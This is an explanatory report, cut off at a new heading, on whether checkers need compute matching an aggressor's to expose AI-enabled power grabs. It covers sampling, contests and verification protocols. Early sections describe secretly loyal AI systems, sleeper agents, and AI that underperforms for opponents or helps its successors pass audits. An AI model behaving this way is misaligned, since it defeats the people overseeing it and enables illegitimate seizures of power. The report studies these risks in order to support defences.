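# Does checking an AI-enabled power grab take as much compute as carrying it out?

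## What an AI-enabled power grab is, and what matching its compute would mean

An AI-enabled power grab is an attempt by a person, company or government to seize power, or abuse power they already hold, by having AI systems do work that would otherwise take the cooperation of many people. The idea extends the older study of coups. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, describes two kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, senior officers send troops to occupy key buildings and announce over the radio that they have won. In an executive coup, a head of state who took office lawfully packs the courts and legislature with loyalists and rewrites the law until no check on the office remains. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and was widely regarded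 as authoritarian by 2020.

Both kinds of coup need helpers, and helpers can refuse. Soldiers in established democracies expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, so a general who wants to overthrow it has few people to ask. AI may remove that obstacle. Some people go further and conclude that whoever has the most computing power could use AI to seize or abuse power, and that nobody with less could stop them. In this report, the aggressor is the person, company or state that uses AI in this way, and a checker is anyone who tries to expose, document, challenge or resist it, such as an auditor, reporter, court, rival or citizen. The question is which kinds of check, if any, need computing power on the aggressor's scale.

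### Three routes to a coup, and a way without one

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to a coup in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, which they say were far beyond the AI of April 2025.

One route to a power grab is for a leader to replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems loyal only to him. In one scenario, a state buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to command them, and the engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. Nobody has to hide anything for this to happen. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that under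 current American law it might be completely legal to program such robots to follow the president's instructions. A checker who can read the command rules hardly needs AI to see the problem, but the scenario lacks anyone able and willing to block the purchase.

Another route to a power grab is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group. For example, a chief executive who has replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the one after it with the same loyalty, and eventually the company would supply the systems that run an army. The army would test them before buying, but by then the company's internal systems may have put a great deal of effort into making sure their successors pass. Researchers have already built proof-of-concept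 "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until some condition triggers a different behavior.

The difference in computing power matters most directly on the exclusive access route, where a few executives or officials use capabilities that nobody else has to hack military systems, design weapons in secret, or run an ordinary political campaign with far better strategy than their opponents. Forethought expects that a single project's AI could put more intellectual labor into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If that is right, building a private army would no longer have to be slow or visible.

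These routes reinforce one another, and one interaction is a particular problem for checkers. A secretly loyal system could help its master fully while deliberately underperforming for everyone else, or could give his opponents bad advice. A checker who rents AI from the aggressor may therefore have a tool that fails when it is most needed.

Power could become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described an America that still holds elections, but where small groups inside the parties pick the candidates with help from biased AI systems run by the big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and they are content because they're getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. She thinks this could result from deliberate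 power grabs, economic change or a public that can no longer make sense of events, and most likely from a mixture of these. Replacing workers with AI would also make strikes and refusals less effective.

This slower version is harder for a checker in one respect. An auditor who finds a backdoor in a military system has evidence anyone would recognize as a crime, while someone who documents the gradual change has a series of decisions, many of them legal, and must persuade people that together they amount to a loss of self-government. Hadshar takes seriously the objection that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome and so would resist it. She replies that change may be too fast, that wars or unemployment may hold people's attention, and that rising wealth may buy off many of those who could resist.

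### Compute, training and open weights

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems. It can be measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), chips or money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks the industry, divides the largest developers' compute into research, training and inference (running a finished model).

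A developer trains a model before anyone can use it, feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Test-time compute is the compute used afterwards, while the trained model works on tasks, and it grows with the number of tasks, the number of copies running and how long each copy works. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, repeat press figures of more than $100 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and about $700,000 a day to operate ChatGPT. At that rate, the operating costs pass $100 million in under five months. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, spending more on either training or test-time compute allows AI capabilities to advance.

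A checker doesn't have to train its own model if it uses one with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. By mid-2023, people had adapted Meta's LLaMA model to run on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded copy, which matters if the aggressor is the company that sells the best models.

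Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that most people who download an open model can use it but can't improve it, because that takes the compute and expertise of a frontier developer. The best open models also trail the best closed ones by some months. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that open weights are necessary but not sufficient for shared control of AI as long as the data, compute and documentation behind the model stay closed. For a checker, the closed data is probably the most troubling part, because the parameters alone don't show what the developer trained the model to do.

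### Three things "matching" could mean

A checker has parity when it has about as much compute as the aggressor. The compute ratio, the aggressor's compute divided by the checker's, measures how far the checker is from parity. People who say that a checker must "match" an aggressor can mean three different things, which require vastly different amounts of compute.

They may mean that the checker needs an equally capable model, which can take few resources. If a developer lets a parliamentary committee use the same system as the president's office, the committee immediately matches the president in this sense, whatever its budget.

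They may mean an equal number of running copies, each working as long as the aggressor's, in which case the compute needed grows with every copy. Forethought treats unequal access to compute as a separate danger. Even if everybody has access to the same model, a few people could still hold the advantage if getting the best results from it takes a lot of inference compute and they control most of that compute. For AI research inside companies, Forethought recommends that no single team or small group of executives have much more powerful capabilities than anyone else, whether through better models or more compute.

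Or they may mean equal total compute, including what goes into research and training for the next model as well as running the current one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers rival states that agree to keep their AI capabilities roughly equal. If AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms, the state with more total compute can run more of them on that search, get better AI research assistants as a result, and pull ahead again. So a checker with the same model today but less total compute can fall behind within a few rounds of research. Even if both sides have equal general-purpose AI, other changes can still upset a balance of power.

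Suppose a newsroom uses the same model as a ministry but runs a thousandth as many copies. It has matched the ministry's model but not its compute, and the compute ratio is 1,000. Whether this puts the newsroom at a disadvantage depends on the task. One copy can read a leaked contract, but reading everything the ministry publishes in a year takes far more compute.

### How large the gap could be

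Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could likely afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, equivalent to a labor force of 5 million to 50 billion people. The range is wide because the estimate assumes that AI will do as much with each operation as a human brain does, and nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. The figures in use run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second. The estimate also assumes that copies think at human speed and work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for an American worker, which multiplies the labor force by nearly five. Without the adjustment for hours, the range is one million to ten billion copies. Both ends imply the same hardware, about 10²³ operations per second, so the uncertainty is mostly about how many copies that hardware could run.

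Roughly 20 million people worldwide do research and development full time. The low end of the range would give one company the equivalent of a quarter of them, and the high end 2,500 times as many. Forethought says one project could outwork the entire world by orders of magnitude in military research, hacking and strategic planning. At the low end, this could hold only for fields that employ few people. The estimate leaves out skill, which could add a factor of ten or more. It also leaves out speed, because the owner of a fixed amount of compute can choose between many copies at human pace and fewer, faster ones.

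Later figures suggest that the low end is already out of date as a count of workers, though not as a count of experts. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a speculative estimate that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers on a narrow set of tasks. A newer report by Jason Li, in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, covers the world's supply of AI chips. Li estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents if they use efficient open models. If each agent works at human pace for about five times as many hours as a person, the frontier figure equals roughly 160 to 830 million workers for the whole industry. A figure of 50 billion for a single company by 2030 therefore looks like a stretch, though perhaps less of one given Epoch AI's finding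 that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

The *Compute Forecast* that accompanies the scenario AI 2027 counts differently but reaches a figure in the same range. It projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed, equivalent to about 50 million copies at human speed.

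When compute gets cheaper, the checker and the aggressor can both run more AI copies for the same money, so the ratio between them stays the same. A checker with a thousandth of the aggressor's compute faces a thousand copies for each of its own, whether the aggressor runs a million copies or a billion.

### Three answers

One answer is that checking takes little compute, because exposing an abuse is easier than carrying it out. One document or one provably false statement is enough to expose a long plan that the aggressor has to carry out without a slip. Davidson's account of coups lends this some support, although he doesn't draw the conclusion himself. Following Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he told AXRP that a coup succeeds when soldiers believe that it already has. A tenth of the armed forces can be enough if the rest hear no contradiction and do nothing. Such a plan should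 be vulnerable to a well-timed and believable contradiction, which doesn't sound like it would take much compute. Slater and Masiello raise a related possibility about markets, that for many uses a model only has to be good enough. Defenders of open weights similarly argue that ordinary people can use open models to protect themselves.

Contradicting an aggressor's claims requires evidence, and the contradiction has to reach people. A secret loyalty may leave no document to leak. An aggressor who can break into military communications, a case Forethought discusses, can make a coup look as if it has already succeeded and drown out anyone who says otherwise.

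Forethought argues that many checks need comparable capability. If one project is far ahead, it may be the only body with the expertise to examine its own systems, and its audits would be unreliable because the AI carrying them out might share any hidden loyalty in those systems. So Forethought wants developers to share access among several parties: AI research capabilities with employees and auditors, hacking capabilities first with those who secure critical systems, and strategic advice with nearly everybody. Where a capability can't be public, trusted outsiders should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. Hadshar, speaking to Qureshi, named legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, and also wanted compute itself spread more widely. Most of these proposals call for access to the same model, which is a much smaller demand than an equal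 compute budget. Forethought concedes that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of the safeguards. Shared access looks like an obvious one to cut.

Others consider information and institutions more important than compute. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses its best systems only internally, to improve its own AI. If most of the gains come from better software, the company needs little new hardware, so outsiders who watch for chip purchases and new data centers get no warning. Regulators react slowly, and unions have little power over a firm that employs few people. An outsider with equal compute but no view into the company would have nothing to use it on. The paper proposes rules about who may use internal systems, oversight bodies, and disclosure to selected staff and government agencies. Forethought supports much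 of this and wants auditors to see a model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it.

So the last two answers are compatible, and the dispute is over whether a checker runs short of compute or access first. Hadshar gives a reason to think it could be compute even for a checker with full access, since she expects events and information to come too fast for people to keep up without AI to filter them. Suppose one auditor has a company's complete files and a two-year-old model, while another has the newest model but only the company's public statements. Someone who thinks capability is the bottleneck should be uneasy about the first auditor, someone who thinks access is the bottleneck should expect very little from the second, and someone who thinks checking takes little compute should expect either of them to find enough.

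## How the cost of a check grows with the size of the abuse

Whether either auditor runs short of compute depends on how much work the check takes and how that work grows with the size of the abuse. Suppose a country has ten million names on its electoral register, and its interior ministry uses AI to strike off people who are likely to vote for the opposition. A campaigner who suspects this could respond in several ways, and the work grows very differently for each.

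An investigator might get hold of the order that set the policy. Reading it takes the same few minutes whether a ministry struck off a thousand people or a million. Finding the order and showing that it's genuine may take a lot of work, but that work doesn't grow with the number of victims either.

Without the order, she could pick a few hundred names at random from last year's register and find out whether the ministry removed any of them wrongly. The work this takes hardly changes with the length of the register.

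Getting people back on the register is a much bigger job because somebody has to look at every case. The work grows with the number of people affected, as it does when persuading a whole population that the ministry lied. If an AI system needs six minutes per name, 300 names take 30 hours and ten million names take a million hours, or about 114 copies running nonstop for a year. That's a lot for a local campaign, but tiny next to the millions of copies Forethought thinks one company could run by 2030. So a per-person check can take a lot of compute without the checkers needing nearly as much as the people they are checking.

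She could also sue, and then the ministry would hire lawyers. She can't know in advance what winning will cost, because that depends on how much the ministry spends. This is a contest cost, the kind that should worry a checker with little compute.

Most investigations combine these methods. A newspaper may start with a leaked order, use a sample to show that officials followed it, and end up in court, where the case can cost far more than all the earlier work.

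### Sampling

Suppose a share p of the records contains an abuse and the checker draws n records at random. Each draw misses the abuse with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one abusive record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the records show the abuse and a checker draws 300 at random, the chance of missing it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of catching it is about 95%. Another 159 draws raise that to 99%. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 draws work as well on ten million records as on a hundred thousand. They work slightly better on very small sets if the checker never draws the same record twice (about 97% for a thousand records).

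To have a 95% chance of finding at least one abused record, the checker needs to draw roughly 3/p records, where p is the share that were abused. That means 300 draws if one record in a hundred was abused, 3,000 if one in a thousand was, and three million if one in a million was. At that point she might as well read everything. A ministry that expects a sample of 300 can therefore lower its risk of being caught by abusing fewer records. If it wrongly removes 0.1% of the names, the sample has only a 26% chance of including one of them. But 0.1% of the register is 10,000 voters, which is enough to steal only a close election.

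Computer scientists use the same arithmetic to check on companies that store data. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a client can confirm that a server it doesn't trust still has its files, without downloading them. The client asks for proof about randomly chosen blocks and checks the answers against a small, fixed amount of data that it kept. Sampling could miss the loss of a few blocks, so engineers can first encode the file so that the client can rebuild small losses, but nothing comparable protects a few voters whom a sample misses.

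The formula holds only under three conditions, and a determined aggressor will attack all of them. One is that the draws are random. If the ministry chooses which records the auditor sees, it can set its own chance of being caught. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board requires auditors to give every item a chance of selection. The formula is stricter, because it needs abusive records to have the same chance as the others. The ministry should therefore hand over the full list of records before anyone draws the sample.

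The records also have to be complete. An auditor who confirms the debts a company has recorded can't discover debts it left out, according to *AS 2315*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on sampling. The campaigner should therefore draw from last year's register, which still has the missing names. Where no older or independent list exists, a larger sample of the ministry's own records won't help.

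Finally, the checker has to recognize the abuse when she sees it. PCAOB warns that an auditor may examine a document and still miss a misstatement in it, so a check could fail even if it covered every item. Suppose the auditor with complete files has a two-year-old model that detects only half of the wrongful removals it reads. A sample of 300 records then has a 78% chance of catching an abuse that affects 1% of records, instead of 95%, and doubling the sample makes up the difference. But if the ministry disguises every removal in a way the model can't detect, a larger sample won't help, and the auditor needs a better model or a human expert.

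One wrongful removal in a sample shows that the ministry made a mistake, but the campaigner may want to show that it targeted the opposition. That requires comparing how often the ministry removed each party's supporters, which takes a larger sample.

### Contests

Economists use contest functions to model lawsuits, lobbying, advertising and wars. These functions turn the effort on each side into a probability of winning. The most popular one, which Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, show can be derived in several different ways, gives the checker a chance of

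c^r / (c^r + a^r)

where c is the checker's effort, a is the aggressor's, and r measures how much effort decides the outcome. When r is close to zero, the contest is a coin toss whatever anyone spends. When r is extremely large, the side that spends more wins almost every time.

Suppose the aggressor puts in 100 times as much effort as the checker. At r = 1, the checker wins 1 time in 101, or about 1%. At r = 0.25, the aggressor's advantage shrinks to the fourth root of 100, about 3.2, and the checker wins about 24% of the time. A low r improves the odds of a checker who is far behind, but if the two sides differ only in effort, she must still match the aggressor's effort to have a 50% chance, whatever r is.

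*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares the case r = 1 to a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found something close to this when he trained about 200 AI models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. A model with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time. Jones noticed that the same thing happens if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player's chance of winning is its share of all the numbers.

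Neumann and Gros (2022) fitted the same function to two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and found an r of 0.55 for both. They calculated that Jones's Hex data imply an r of about 1.3, and they couldn't explain why the games differ. The table gives the checker's chance of winning at these values of r.

| Aggressor's effort relative to the checker's | r = 0.25 | r = 0.55 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
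|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 36% | 22% | 9% | 5% |
| 100 times | 24% | 7% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 times | 15% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Even between simple board games, r varies enough to change the weaker side's chances about thirtyfold at a ratio of 100. In these games extra compute also stopped helping once a model played almost perfectly, and it's unclear whether a court case or a public argument has a similar limit. These were small game-playing systems, so I would not apply their values of r to politics. Jia and colleagues report that economists have done little work on estimating contest functions from real contests, partly because effort is so hard to observe. The 1% and 24% above illustrate how much the outcome depends on r, and I would not trust any claim to know its value for a constitutional lawsuit.

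The outcome of a lawsuit also depends on who is right. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, conclude that whether courts deliver justice depends on how much effort affects the outcome compared with the defendant's true fault. A common model multiplies each side's effort by a weight for the merits of its case. If the merits favor the checker 99 to 1, she has about even odds of winning despite a hundredfold disadvantage in effort at r = 1. If they favor her 9 to 1, which most lawyers would still call a strong case, her chance with the same disadvantage is only about 8%.

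Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, are more optimistic about the weaker side's chances. In their model, a fraction of each side's arguments is unsound, and the opponent can use those arguments against that side. If 30% of the ministry's arguments are unsound, the campaigner has at least a 30% chance of winning however much the ministry spends, because its extra arguments also give her more unsound ones to use. This is an assumption about courts, not an estimate from real trials. The model also treats the quality of the arguments as fixed, whereas a ministry with very capable AI might use it to find better ones.

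Cheaper compute makes reading 300 files cheaper, but it doesn't help in a contest, where only the ratio between the two sides counts. Fogelson and colleagues prove a related result about the capabilities of two developers, one whose training spending grows exponentially and one on a fixed budget, assuming that both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure of performance with an upper limit, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. For example, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer has little room to do better against him. But the gap can widen for a long time before it closes, and where the reward goes to whoever ranks first, the bigger spender may keep winning by ever smaller margins. So a checker who only needs to read a register correctly can expect to catch up, while one who has to out-argue the ministry may not.

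### One success against many steps

A simple formula expresses the idea that exposing a plan is easier than carrying it out. If a plan has n independent steps and each has a probability e of going wrong, the whole plan succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. Fogelson and colleagues use this formula to explain how long a task an AI system can complete, but it also applies to a conspiracy. A plan with 300 independent steps, each with a 1% chance of exposure, stays secret about 5% of the time. This is the sampling formula written as the aggressor's chance of escaping detection, with each step giving the checker another draw.

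Needing only one success also helps a checker in contests, as long as the outcome doesn't depend too strongly on effort. Suppose she splits her effort evenly between five independent lawsuits, and the ministry puts 100 times her total effort into each. At r = 0.25, she has about a 62% chance of winning at least one, compared with 24% if she puts everything into a single case. At r = 1, her chance is about 1% either way.

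The argument has limits, though. AI may lower the chance of exposure at each step by replacing the people who would have talked. If that chance falls from 1% to 0.1%, the plan with 300 steps stays secret 74% of the time. The steps also may not be independent, since one loyal official in the right office could cover up all of them. And the argument doesn't apply to abuses with no secret steps, like the robot soldiers whose command rules anyone could read.

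To stop the aggressor, the checker also has to find the evidence, show that it's genuine, get it to the public, and persuade someone with the power to act. If each step works 80% of the time, all four work only 41% of the time. So the idea that the checker needs only one success fits finding the evidence much better than it fits stopping the aggressor.

The aggressor can respond to a check by hiding the abuse, either by keeping orders off the record or by keeping the abuse rare enough for a sample to miss. Delaying the check is often easier. A ministry can hold back its files until after the election, when the new government is already in office, without refuting anything. Delay also costs the campaigner money every month, and the side with more money can usually wait longer.

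The ministry's best option may be to turn a quick check into a dispute. If the campaigner publishes the order, the ministry can call it a forgery, hire experts to say so, and sue her. Reading the order still takes a few minutes, but the outcome now depends on who can produce more testimony and keep paying lawyers. The campaigner's best protection is to have the rules settled before a dispute starts. If the law requires the ministry to publish each year's register, and an independent body draws the names in public, the ministry will find it much harder to contest the result.

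## When verifying a claim is cheaper than producing it

A leaked order is useful to the campaigner because somebody else has already searched the ministry's files, and she only has to read a page and confirm that it's genuine. Computer scientists use the term "asymmetry of verification" for cases where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. In those cases, a checker with very little compute can test a claim by an aggressor with a great deal of it. People disagree about how common these cases are, especially when the aggressor is trying to hide something.

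### Checks that cost less than the work

Solving a sudoku means filling in the grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9, which can involve trying many combinations and backing out of dead ends. You can check a finished grid by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes, however long it took to solve.

The finished grid is a certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone confirm a claim quickly. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives other examples. You can confirm in a split second that two 1,000-digit primes multiply to a given number, but finding them from the number alone is practically impossible. Solving some optimization problems also produces a certificate, so a phone can confirm a solution that took a powerful computer to find.

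A checker can sometimes use randomness instead of a certificate. Suppose a company claims that C is the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, each with n rows and n columns. AI models use most of their compute on multiplications like this one. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, because each of the n² entries in the answer needs n multiplications. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the result. The checker picks a random column r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about n² steps, so one round, which has three such multiplications, takes about 3n².

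If C is correct, the two sides always agree. If any entry is wrong, they disagree at least half the time. To see why, let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry in row i and column j of D isn't zero. Fix every digit of r except the j-th. Row i of D times r then has different values when the j-th digit is 0 and when it's 1, so at most one of them can be zero and hide the error. After 20 rounds with fresh random digits, a wrong answer passes less than one time in a million. For n = 10,000, the multiplication takes a trillion steps and the 20 rounds take six billion, about 170 times fewer, and that ratio grows with n.

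Sampling records is far less likely to catch an isolated error than this check. A checker who recalculated 300 random entries of C would almost certainly miss a single wrong one among 100 million, whereas each round of Freivalds's method adds up about half the columns of the matrix. The method works because exact rules tie the product to the inputs. No such rules link the names on an electoral register, so one wrongful removal leaves the rest of the register looking normal.

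Mathematical proofs can take years to find and months to review. If the author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check each step against the rules of logic, in a time that depends on the proof's length and not on how long it took to find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, did this for one of their theorems, and they advise readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the formal version over the one in the paper. The same three researchers later made a mistake in the main theorem of another paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), because of how they had defined a key condition. Three other researchers found and fixed it, and are now co-authors. A proof checker should have rejected the faulty proof if someone had written it in Lean.

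Even then, the program confirms only the statement as written. A person still has to read it and decide whether it means what everybody thinks it means.

### Which claims about power are easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees what a good answer is, checking an answer takes seconds, people can check many answers at once, the result of the check closely follows the quality of the answer (low noise), and the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ranking matters mainly for training, and a checker who wants to know whether an abuse happened can usually do without it. The table applies the other four properties to claims about the ministry and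 its government.

| Claim | Do people agree what would settle it? | How long does one check take? | Can a checker do many at once? | How noisy is the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry struck off a voter who was still eligible | Mostly, since the law lists the grounds for removal | Minutes, with last year's register and proof of address | Yes | Low, if the documents are genuine |
| This order came from the minister's office | Yes | Seconds with a digital signature, perhaps weeks without | Only with signatures | Low, unless someone stole the signing key |
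| The ministry targeted opposition voters | Partly, since there may be an innocent explanation | Days or weeks, because it needs many records | No | Moderate |
| The country is losing its self-government | No | Years | No | High |

Claims about single acts are easier to verify than claims about patterns or intentions. The gradual concentration of power that Hadshar described meets none of the conditions that make a claim easy to verify. So the facts that take the least compute to establish are often not the ones a checker most wants. Even if she shows that a few hundred removals were wrongful, somebody still has to argue that they were part of a plot against the opposition.

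Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. For example, an answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem that would otherwise be hard to mark. An archived copy of last year's register and a published list of lawful grounds for removal would likewise make checking easier for the campaigner, and every other checker could use them too.

Verifier's law also helps the aggressor, who can train his systems against any test he can run often with little compute. This does no harm with a sudoku, because the only way to pass the test is to solve the puzzle. But if a watchdog publishes software that flags voter removal letters with suspicious wording, the ministry can rewrite each letter until the software no longer flags it, and still remove the voter from the register. A checker who relies on signs of abuse therefore has good reason to keep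 her test private.

Some claims take as much work to check as to make, or more. Wei's examples include adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as doing the addition, and proposing a new diet, which takes a sentence to state and years to test. "This surveillance program prevents terrorism" is like the diet claim. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it, so fact-checkers struggle to keep up with large numbers of false claims.

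### Making the strong party prove it

An auditor who doesn't have enough compute to repeat a company's computation may be able to make the company prove that it did the computation correctly. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover whom she doesn't trust. She chooses her questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. A false answer to one question forces him to give false answers to later ones, until he has to make a false claim simple enough for her to check herself.

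In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that such a verifier can check some computations in exponentially less time than they take to run, if the prover has unlimited computing power. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum adapted the idea to provers with ordinary computers, in a paper subtitled "Interactive Proofs for Muggles". As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, the prover runs a computation of practical length, and the verifier needs only time proportional to the size of the input, far less than the computation itself takes.

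The checker doesn't need as much compute as the aggressor here, because the aggressor has to produce the proof, which can take a lot of compute. *Verde* (2025) gives figures for cryptographic proofs, a related technique, on a neural network with 125 million parameters. Proving a single pass through the network takes over a minute, and proving one step of training takes about 15 minutes. The largest models are probably thousands of times bigger. The aggressor also has to take part. If a ministry refuses to prove anything and no law compels it to cooperate, the campaigner learns only that it refused.

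Interactive proofs also need a precisely defined task. They could show that the ministry's program applied its removal formula to all ten million names, but not that the formula was fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems are false in general when a computation consults a black box, such as a human judge whose reasoning nobody can write down as code. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-prover protocols to computations that consult a black box, which may reduce this limitation.

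### Two strong parties and a weak referee

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a procedure by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum that lets a weak referee settle a disagreement between two strong parties, as long as at least one of them is honest. Suppose the ministry runs a program with a trillion steps to decide who stays on the register, and a university runs the same program and gets a different list. The referee asks the ministry for the state of its computation at the halfway point. If the university has the same state there, the error must be in the second half. Otherwise it's in the first. They keep halving the part that contains the error, and after about 40 rounds a single step remains. The referee can run that step herself on a laptop and see who is wrong.

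*Refereed Learning* (2025) calls refereed protocols simpler and much more efficient than those designed for one untrusted prover. *Verde* applies the idea to machine learning, where a client hires several companies to run the same job. With a majority vote she would need most of them to be honest, but with a referee she needs only one. Different chips can round numbers differently, so two honest runs may give different results unless everyone agrees in advance on how to do the arithmetic.

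The referee needs little compute, but the university had to run all trillion steps to know which half contained the error. So refereed delegation needs an honest party with enough compute to repeat the disputed computation, which is much less than the aggressor's whole budget. A university or a large opposition party could plausibly rent the 114 or so AI copies needed to check the whole register in a year, but neither could repeat the training of a frontier model.

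### Repeating a random part of the work

A checker who lacks the compute to repeat a whole computation can repeat part of it if she has a record of the intermediate states. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system for verifying that nobody breaks agreed rules on training large models. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and developers would keep records that show inspectors how the training run produced those weights. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could collect enough untracked chips to train a model in secret.

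An inspector with such records can pick random stretches of the run, repeat the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot within rounding error. The sampling formula for voter records applies here too. If the developer divides the run into 10,000 stretches and falsifies 1% of them, repeating 300 gives the inspector a 95% chance of catching at least one. That takes 3% of the original compute, or about $3 million for a run that cost $100 million.

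Three percent of the training compute is a small amount for a government but a lot for an inspector who has far less compute than the developer. If the run took 100 days and the inspector has a thousandth of the developer's compute, checking the 300 stretches would take her more than eight years. She can shorten this by asking the developer to divide the run into more stretches. If there are 100,000, checking 300 of them takes 300 days, but the developer has to store ten times as many snapshots, and 10,000 snapshots of a model with a trillion parameters already take up about 20 petabytes at two bytes per parameter. She could also run the check on the developer's own machines under supervision, if she trusts the machines.

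Sampling is unlikely to catch a developer who needs to tamper with only a few stretches. If it tampers with five of the 10,000, the inspector's 300 draws have about a 14% chance of including one. A perfect match shows only that the record is accurate. Even if the record includes all the training data, someone still has to look through it, and finding a hidden loyalty in the finished model is a separate problem. Shavit breaks the task of verifying training rules into several narrower technical problems, including a new variant of Proof-of-Learning, in which a developer shows that it did the training it claims. According to *Verde*, methods of this kind are more efficient than cryptographic proofs but lack their formal guarantees.

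### Debate

Refereed delegation settles disputes about arithmetic, but most disputes about power involve judgment. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, who decides which of them was more truthful. Each debater has an incentive to find the flaws in the other's argument, and they narrow the dispute to a point that the judge can settle. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one system writes a large change to a piece of software and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. They argue about a single step, then about a library the function uses, and finally about which version of that library the company runs, which the judge can look up.

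The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited compute. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues drops that assumption with a scheme called doubly-efficient debate. In its simplest version, one debater writes out every step of the work, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs a little more than T steps of work (about T log T). It wins even if its opponent has unlimited compute, which is about the best guarantee a checker could ask for. However, the debaters have to write the full argument in steps that a patient human could have checked from beginning to end.

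The guarantee is also weaker when human judgment is uncertain. Suppose a system is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it estimates a 75% chance that people would find a serious flaw in one study. The other debater can challenge this estimate, and the judge then asks a group of people. The number of people the judge has to ask depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors in such estimates. Theorists call this number constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With the paper's constants, and a final answer that shifts by no more than the judgments do, the judge needs about 20 million opinions on one step. The proof wasn't designed to keep this number low, and the Lean version has different constants, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a body such as a parliamentary committee could settle the matter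 quickly.

### A debater who hides the flaw

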